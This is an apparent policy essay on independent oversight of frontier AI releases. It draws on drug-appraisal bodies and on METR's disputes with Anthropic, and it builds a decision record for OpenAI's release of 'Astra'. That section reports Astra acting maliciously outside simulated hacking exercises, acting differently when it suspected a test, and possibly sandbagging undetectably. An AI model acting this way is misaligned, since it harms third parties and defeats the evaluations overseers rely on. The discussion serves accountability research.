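METR still depends on AI companies for access. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships with them had affected how it designed its review. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties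 to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

Gyges is right that METR can't stop Anthropic from doing anything, but METR has been willing to criticise the company. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that it did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was "very low". METR thought that Anthropic's survey of 16 staff provided little evidence about the overall risk, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic's staff had asked colleagues to criticise the report before publication, but the published version still contained the miscounted answer.

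METR's work inside Anthropic produced a more important disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's threshold for automated research.

Anthropic wrote in its public August report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from numbers in that version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence made the threshold sound further away than Anthropic's own figures did, though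 it was not false. Someone with no stake in the answer would probably have written "about two".

METR also needed Anthropic's permission to publish its evidence. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers advance faster. That is a legitimate reason, and METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that redactions had occurred. But a company can make criticism much less persuasive by removing the evidence for it, even if the criticism itself is published unchanged.

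### What employees fear

Employees see more than any visiting evaluator, and some are worried. In November, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, who said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be made public safely. Researchers and other staff feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought their leaders were out of touch with how serious the risks had become.

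OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and a week later it disclosed its pause on new releases.

The sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't tell what proportion of staff agree with them. But many AI employees own shares in their companies and would gain financially from a successful release, so a warning from them deserves more weight than a reassurance.

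Anthropic's policy lets staff report possible violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive outside that officer's control. Anthropic also promises to protect them from retaliation and to update the board every quarter. These are good protections for someone who has seen the company break a rule, but they are less useful to someone who thinks a release follows every rule and is still too dangerous, because the policy leaves that judgement to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. A company could deal with this by asking the staff who tested a model to vote anonymously on its release and giving the board the result before the launch.

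### The case against separating the roles

The staff who built a model know which tools bring out its best performance, and an outsider may take weeks to learn what they could explain in an afternoon. This expertise is mainly a reason to let the company run the tests rather than judge the results. NICE uses drug companies' knowledge of their products by letting them submit evidence and answer questions, but it gives the judgement to someone else.

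Outside evaluators also have interests. They need access and sometimes money, and they may hope for jobs. Some may be inclined to exaggerate the danger. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophes caused by AI. An organisation that exists to find dangerous behaviour may also raise money more easily when it finds some.

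Funding is the easier of these problems to fix. Developers could pay fixed fees into a common pool, and a separate body could choose the evaluator for each model, so that no evaluator would lose income by upsetting a company. A legal right of access would remove evaluators' fear of not being invited back. Neither measure would do much about friendships in a field where most of the experts know each other, but conflicted experts could advise without voting, as the health rules allow.

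Public bodies have interests too. Fees from drug companies cover about two-thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs, and a government that might buy a stake in OpenAI would have its own reasons to want a successful launch. This weakens the case for giving one agency the whole decision, but it doesn't strengthen the case for leaving everything to the company, whose financial interest in a release is larger and more direct. Aducanumab suggests that two outside bodies with different interests are safer than one, since Medicare had to pay for the drug and so had a reason to doubt it that the FDA lacked.

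### Evidence that would help to settle the question

Nobody has yet shown how often an independent decision-maker would decide differently about an AI model than its developer, but two cases offer hints. SecureBio's findings led OpenAI to change GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch. This shows that outside testing can improve a model, though OpenAI still made the decision. Five days after METR published its doubts, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. METR may have influenced that announcement, or Anthropic may have been about to make it anyway.

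Developers could learn more about how conflicts of interest affect their decisions by running shadow decisions, in which an outside panel gets the same evidence as the company's decision-makers and writes down what it would do before learning what they chose. Publishing both decisions after the launch would show how often they differed and why. Developers would learn little from agreement until they had compared decisions on many releases, just as ten failed attempts at a task don't rule out a capability.

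A second experiment could test whether being chosen and paid by the developer biases evaluators. Two teams would evaluate the same model with the same access. The developer would choose and pay one team, while an independent body would choose the other at random from a list of qualified evaluators and pay it from a common pool. If the developer's teams consistently reported milder findings over a dozen models, that would be much stronger evidence of bias than the drug studies, because the sponsored and independent researchers in those studies usually examined different things.

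A panel that often disagreed with developers would not necessarily make better decisions. One that always voted to delay, for example, might prevent very little harm. Researchers would also have to check later incidents to see whether the models the panel wanted to hold back caused more harm than those it would have released. If the panel rarely disagreed, or its objections did not predict harm, developers and governments would do better to spend the money on improving the tests.

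## Records that let outsiders check a decision

An outside panel making shadow decisions would see the company's evidence. Everyone else has to judge a release from what the company publishes, and people disagree about how much of its reasoning it should have to publish. Some want nearly all of it, because a company that judges its own product can leave out whatever weakens its case. Others think the company should publish its main results and conclusions and show the rest only to a few reviewers. A full account of how testers got past a filter would help attackers do the same, and details of how a company speeds up its research would help its competitors.

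How much outsiders need to see depends on what they want to check:

- Procedure: did the company follow its own rules?
- Reasoning: does its conclusion follow from the evidence?
- Challenge: can someone who finds a serious mistake get the decision reconsidered?

To check the procedure, outsiders need mostly harmless facts, such as the date of a meeting, the version of the rules in force and what the advisers recommended. They need test results, assumptions and calculations to check the reasoning, and some of these are sensitive. To challenge the decision, they need reasons specific enough to dispute and somebody with the power to reopen it, and publishing more documents can't give anyone that power.

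### What NICE publishes

NICE releases its committee papers, often hundreds of pages long, along with its draft guidance. They include the company's submission, the outside group's questions about it, the company's answers, the group's critique, and statements from patients and doctors. Members of the public can also watch the first part of a committee meeting, before the private discussion.

For each disputed point, NICE then explains in the guidance what the company assumed, what the outside group and the experts thought, and what the committee concluded and why. Readers of the lecanemab guidance can see which assumptions made the company's estimate differ from the committee's.

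NICE blacks out some figures, including unpublished results and commercial information that a company has asked it to protect. It often hides the price the NHS pays, because many companies give the NHS a secret discount. In the invented example used earlier, a £5,500 discount would cut the ICER from £30,000 to £25,000, and a reader who knew only the list price couldn't reproduce the lower figure.

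The committee and the outside group see the real price. NICE therefore publishes its reasons and shows the full evidence to a few people the company didn't choose. AI developers could copy this compromise, but only if someone else picks the reviewers.

### Appeals and the Eisai ruling

A company, patient group or other organisation that took part in an appraisal has 15 working days to appeal against the final draft guidance. The organisation must argue that NICE acted unfairly, exceeded its powers, or made a recommendation that is unreasonable in light of the evidence, rather than simply disagree with the committee.

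People who had no part in the appraisal hear the appeal. They can't write a new recommendation, but they can send the case back to the committee, as they did with donanemab. Lilly's complaint about the late document concerned fairness, and its complaint about carers concerned whether the committee had judged the evidence reasonably. An organisation that loses its appeal can still go to court, where a judge decides whether NICE acted lawfully, not whether the drug is worth the money.

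The most useful court case for AI concerned donepezil, an Alzheimer's drug from Eisai. In 2006 NICE limited the drug to people with moderate disease, partly because an economic model showed it was poor value for those with mild disease. NICE gave Eisai a read-only copy of the model, so Eisai could look at the spreadsheet but couldn't change an assumption and run it again.

Eisai asked for a working copy of the model. NICE refused, arguing that the company could comment properly without one and that releasing it would cause confidentiality problems and delay. The High Court accepted NICE's position on this point in 2007, but the Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in May 2008. The appeal court held that fairness required NICE to provide a working copy, because the model was central to the decision and Eisai couldn't properly test its reliability without one.

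Eisai got the model, but NICE kept the restriction in 2009 after considering the new comments. In 2011, after a fresh appraisal, NICE extended the drug to mild disease. The right to test the model was still worth having, because outsiders couldn't tell whether the restriction depended on a mistake until someone had rerun the model.

A system card is more like Eisai's read-only copy than a working model. Readers of Astra's card can see that OpenAI chose a cutoff of 0.60 for a protein test, but they can't regrade the answers or see how different assumptions would change the conclusion. To do both, a reviewer would need the individual answers, the grading software and any calculation of risk, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary.

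The ruling gives nobody a right to those files, because it concerns the fairness of an English public body and OpenAI is a private American company making its own decision. It would be a better precedent for a licensing authority, since a developer refused a licence could reasonably ask for a working copy of any calculation the authority had used in refusing it.

### System cards and Risk Reports

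OpenAI's card for Astra and Anthropic's Risk Reports are both long public records, but they cover different things.

| | OpenAI's system card for Astra | Anthropic's Risk Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Release day, with later corrections | Every three to six months |
| Scope | One model, with later appendices on related products | All public models and some internal ones |
| Main content | Test results and safeguards | The case that the remaining risk is acceptable |
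| Earlier decisions | Corrections to the card | Changes to protections, missed goals and some internal deployments |
| Withheld material | A public summary replaces an internal safeguards report | Anthropic discloses each redaction |

The system card is more useful for judging a particular release because it comes out at the same time and describes the model in detail, while the Risk Report is more useful for judging the company's reasoning. Someone who wants to know why Anthropic released a given model may have to find the evidence in the system card and much of the argument in a Risk Report published months earlier or later.

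Both companies also record changes to their documents. In the month after Astra's release, OpenAI added six dated entries to the card's change log. It corrected health scores that a faulty setup had distorted, for example. It also removed a comparison chart "to reduce confusion", and readers of the current card can't see what the chart showed. A change log is much more useful if the old version stays available. Anthropic publishes past versions of its safety policy and marks the changes in most of them. Five versions took effect between February and July 2026, so without this record an auditor would struggle to tell which rules applied to which model.

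### What a test report should include

Even a long system card can leave out what readers need to interpret a score. In 2025 McCaslin and colleagues proposed a reporting standard called STREAM, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It begins with chemical and biological benchmarks. Developers should report:

- how the test relates to a real threat, and what result would be worrying
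- how many questions it has, and how the testers wrote and graded them
- which version of the model they tested, and how they tried to draw out its best performance
- the score and its uncertainty
- how human experts did, and who those experts were
- how the results led to the conclusion, including how long staff had to interpret them and whether there was notable disagreement

Astra's card does well on several of these points. One test has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge that people usually pick up in a laboratory. OpenAI explains who wrote the questions and sets its cutoff at 80 per cent, the score from choosing the experts' most common answer to each question. Astra scored 63 per cent but refused many questions. If every refusal counts as correct, its score rises to 90 per cent.

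OpenAI published both figures and used the higher one, which put Astra above the cutoff. Publishing both let readers see how much of the higher figure came from refusals, whereas the lower figure alone would have led them to think the model was below the cutoff. OpenAI also warned that the test may have become too easy to be informative.

The card does less well on the last item in the STREAM list. OpenAI explains which scores led it to treat Astra as having High biological capability and says that laboratory studies might change that conclusion, but it doesn't report whether anyone who interpreted the results disagreed.

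A company could meet every item in STREAM and still make a bad decision. The standard helps readers interpret the tests a company reports, but they can't use it to judge whether the company ran the right tests or whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Redactions and compliance reviews

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives four main reasons for removing material from a public Risk Report: legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The list is not exhaustive. Anthropic promises to disclose each redaction and aims to justify it briefly, though it warns that many of the explanations will be very general. California's law requires developers to describe redactions in the documents it covers and keep the removed information for five years.

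At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the full report, and all staff with regular clearance get a version with few redactions. This is a useful check because many people can notice if the public version is misleading. If they complain, they depend on Anthropic to act, unless they are prepared to go public.

When Anthropic uses outside reviewers, they see everything except material it must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. They have to assess the redactions as well as the argument, and say whether any missing material matters to a point where they disagree with Anthropic. This last duty is particularly valuable because a reader who can't see a figure can still learn that the dispute depends on it.

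When METR reviewed automated research, readers learned about the disagreement but could not settle it because of the redactions. Under the policy, reviewers may criticise Anthropic freely but may not disclose confidential information, such as a model's design, cost or size.

The reviews also come late. An outside reviewer gets a Risk Report within a week of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The company says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, but even then executives would already have decided.

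About once a year, Anthropic also commissions outsiders to check whether it kept the policy's main procedural promises. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewers might confirm that the right people approved a report and that Anthropic published it on time, even if the report's risk estimate was badly wrong. Anthropic doesn't promise in the policy to publish the reviewers' findings.

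A narrow review is still useful because it can cover internal steps that outsiders never see, such as whether the full report went to 200 employees. Procedural promises have also lasted longer than some larger ones. Williams and Freund note that every version of Anthropic's policy up to 2.2 required the company to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer. Version 3.4 keeps that requirement, although Anthropic has dropped its general promise to pause.

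The table shows how far each arrangement lets outsiders make the three checks.

| Arrangement | Procedure | Reasoning | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICE's papers and appeals | Yes | Mostly, apart from confidential data | An appeal panel can send the case back |
| OpenAI's system card | Partly | Partly | No |
| Anthropic's Risk Report with outside review | Partly | Fully for the reviewer, partly for the public | The reviewer can only publish criticism |
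| Anthropic's yearly compliance review | Yes, for the reviewer | No | No |

Both companies are weakest in the last column. OpenAI's board can reverse its executives' decisions, and Anthropic's executives can change their minds, but neither company gives outsiders a formal right to make it reconsider a decision. A critic has to rely on publicity or persuade an official that the company broke the law.

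### A decision record for Astra

The record below adapts the evidence-to-decision form to OpenAI's release of Astra on 3 September 2026. It uses only public documents, mainly the system card and OpenAI's announcement two days earlier. "Partly" means a reader can fill in some of the entry but not enough to check the decision.

| Entry | What the public record contains | Can outsiders fill it in? |
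|---|---|---|
| Question | Whether to release Astra widely, and with which safeguards | Yes |
| Options | Wide release with limits on advanced hacking features, after some delay; no comparison with a longer delay or a release to defenders only | Partly |
| Evidence | Working attacks on a browser and an operating system, many benchmarks, and tests by several outside groups | Yes |
| Certainty | Limits of individual tests, but no overall rating | Partly |
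| Benefits | Wide access to a more capable model and help for defenders, with no estimate of the total gain | Partly |
| Harms | A self-spreading attack, damage to infrastructure, a major theft or disruption in finance, or unauthorised hacking by the model itself; no probabilities | Partly |
| Safeguards | Refusals, filters, monitoring, account bans and vetted access; OpenAI withholds some details | Mostly |
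| Dissent | Nothing about disagreement among the decision-makers | **No** |
| Reasons | The safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm"; no stated limit on the remaining risk | Partly |
| Review date | A general promise to reassess safeguards, with no date | **No** |

The evidence is the strongest part of the record, and OpenAI included findings that didn't favour a release. The UK AI Security Institute ran simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra acted maliciously outside the exercise, such as by trying to get harmful code into another project's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

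OpenAI's own test, based on the Hugging Face break-in, had found no such attacks by Astra. Both results can be right, because the settings and temptations were different. Astra may also have attacked in the Institute's exercises because it recognised that they were simulated. But the card only reports the two results, and a decision record should explain how the company reconciled them. A reader can't tell whether the Institute's finding led to a new safeguard or whether OpenAI thought it unlikely to apply outside a simulation.

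The entry on certainty has a similar gap. Apollo Research, which had three days to test Astra for deception, warned that low rates of bad behaviour were not substantial evidence either way, partly because Astra often mentioned that it might be in a test. OpenAI also concluded from its own experiments that if Astra deliberately did badly on a test and hid it, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". These disclosures are candid, but they lack an overall judgement of how much the findings weakened the case for release.

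To cover benefits and options, OpenAI would have had to compare the release with an alternative. It said, correctly, that defenders need strong tools to find and fix flaws before attackers do. But it could have given the model to vetted defenders for another month while everyone else waited. OpenAI published no estimate of what ordinary users would have lost in that month or how much safer the delay would have made them, and the case for a wide release in September depends on both.

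Outsiders also can't tell from the record whether the Safety Advisory Group supported the release without conditions. OpenAI says that an internal report on safeguards informed the group's recommendation and the leadership's finding that the safeguards were sufficient. This suggests that the company followed the main steps in its framework, but OpenAI doesn't say what the group recommended or when.

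The framework imposes duties as soon as a model reaches Critical, so outsiders need to know when that happened. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk, but OpenAI didn't announce that finding until 1 September. A dated note from the Safety Advisory Group would show when those duties began. The note should also name the version of the framework the group applied, because OpenAI was rewriting it at the time.

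The blank entry for dissent doesn't mean that anybody objected. NICE doesn't usually name committee members who disagree either, but its guidance sets out the arguments on each side. OpenAI could likewise publish the strongest argument against release and explain why it didn't prevail, without naming anyone. A count of votes would help too. Outsiders knew how far the FDA had departed from its advisers on aducanumab because the advisers had voted in public.

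The missing review date could matter more than it seems. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes an "ongoing commitment to reassess safeguards", but a commitment without a date is easy to postpone. A date alone wouldn't be enough, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within eleven weeks. The record should also list events that require a new review, such as a new way round the filters or a new kind of product. On 29 September, less than four weeks after the release, OpenAI added an appendix to the card about always-on agents that run on Astra. If the record had listed new products as a trigger, outsiders could have asked whether the Safety Advisory Group had reconsidered the safeguards for these agents.

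Some of the gaps are there for security reasons, since OpenAI shouldn't publish unfixed flaws or detailed instructions for defeating its filters. But a vote count, a review date, a list of rejected options and the group's recommendation would help attackers very little. The card already has more than 70 figures, and these entries would add about a page.

### Paperwork written after the decision

The main objection to these records is that companies decide first and write the reasons later. Staff would learn which phrases satisfy an auditor, and a more detailed form would only lengthen the justification. People who expect journalists and lawyers to read their notes may also stop writing down their doubts, which would make the record less honest and possibly the decision worse.

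Astra's release gives this objection some support. On 1 September OpenAI announced that the safeguards were good enough for release and that a new wave of red-teaming was still under way. The system card, published two days later, reported that searches for new attacks had found further ways to get help developing exploits, and that OpenAI had added protections against them. It isn't clear whether OpenAI found these attacks before or after it concluded that the safeguards were good enough. Testing never really finishes, so a company can't wait for the last result, but it could publish the date of each important finding beside the date of the decision.

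Before it has the results, a developer can also record the question, the options, the cutoffs and the findings that would stop a release. It could file a dated copy with an outside body, much as the researchers at Active Site registered their laboratory trial in advance. The developer could still change its plan, but it would have to explain the change.

An auditor could examine a few randomly chosen releases each year and compare the final record with earlier drafts and messages. If a tester's warning appeared in a draft but not in the final record, the auditor could ask who removed it and why. This would catch more than a yearly review that only confirms the right document exists. But it would require access to internal messages, which companies will resist.

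Reasons written after a decision still have some value, because later events can contradict them. When Anthropic disclosed the unfiltered contractor chats, for example, outsiders could see which part of its February Risk Report had been incomplete. If the report had said only "we have strong safeguards," they would have had nothing to compare with the disclosure. Anthropic's policy now requires the company either to keep to the protections it describes or to report noteworthy changes.

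The loss of candour is harder to prevent. One solution is to keep a full record for the board and outside reviewers and a shorter one for the public, then publish most of the full record after a year. By then competitors would gain little from details of an old model, though some information about weapons and unrepaired flaws would have to stay secret. Staff might still hold back, but less than if they expected their comments to be published immediately.

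Companies should keep the same records for models they don't release. If a company records that it considered a delay for twenty models and launches all twenty on the planned day, filling out the form probably isn't influencing its decisions. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's pause in November show that companies don't always decide to release. Records of those decisions, with the same entries as the one for Astra, would let outsiders see why the companies decided differently.
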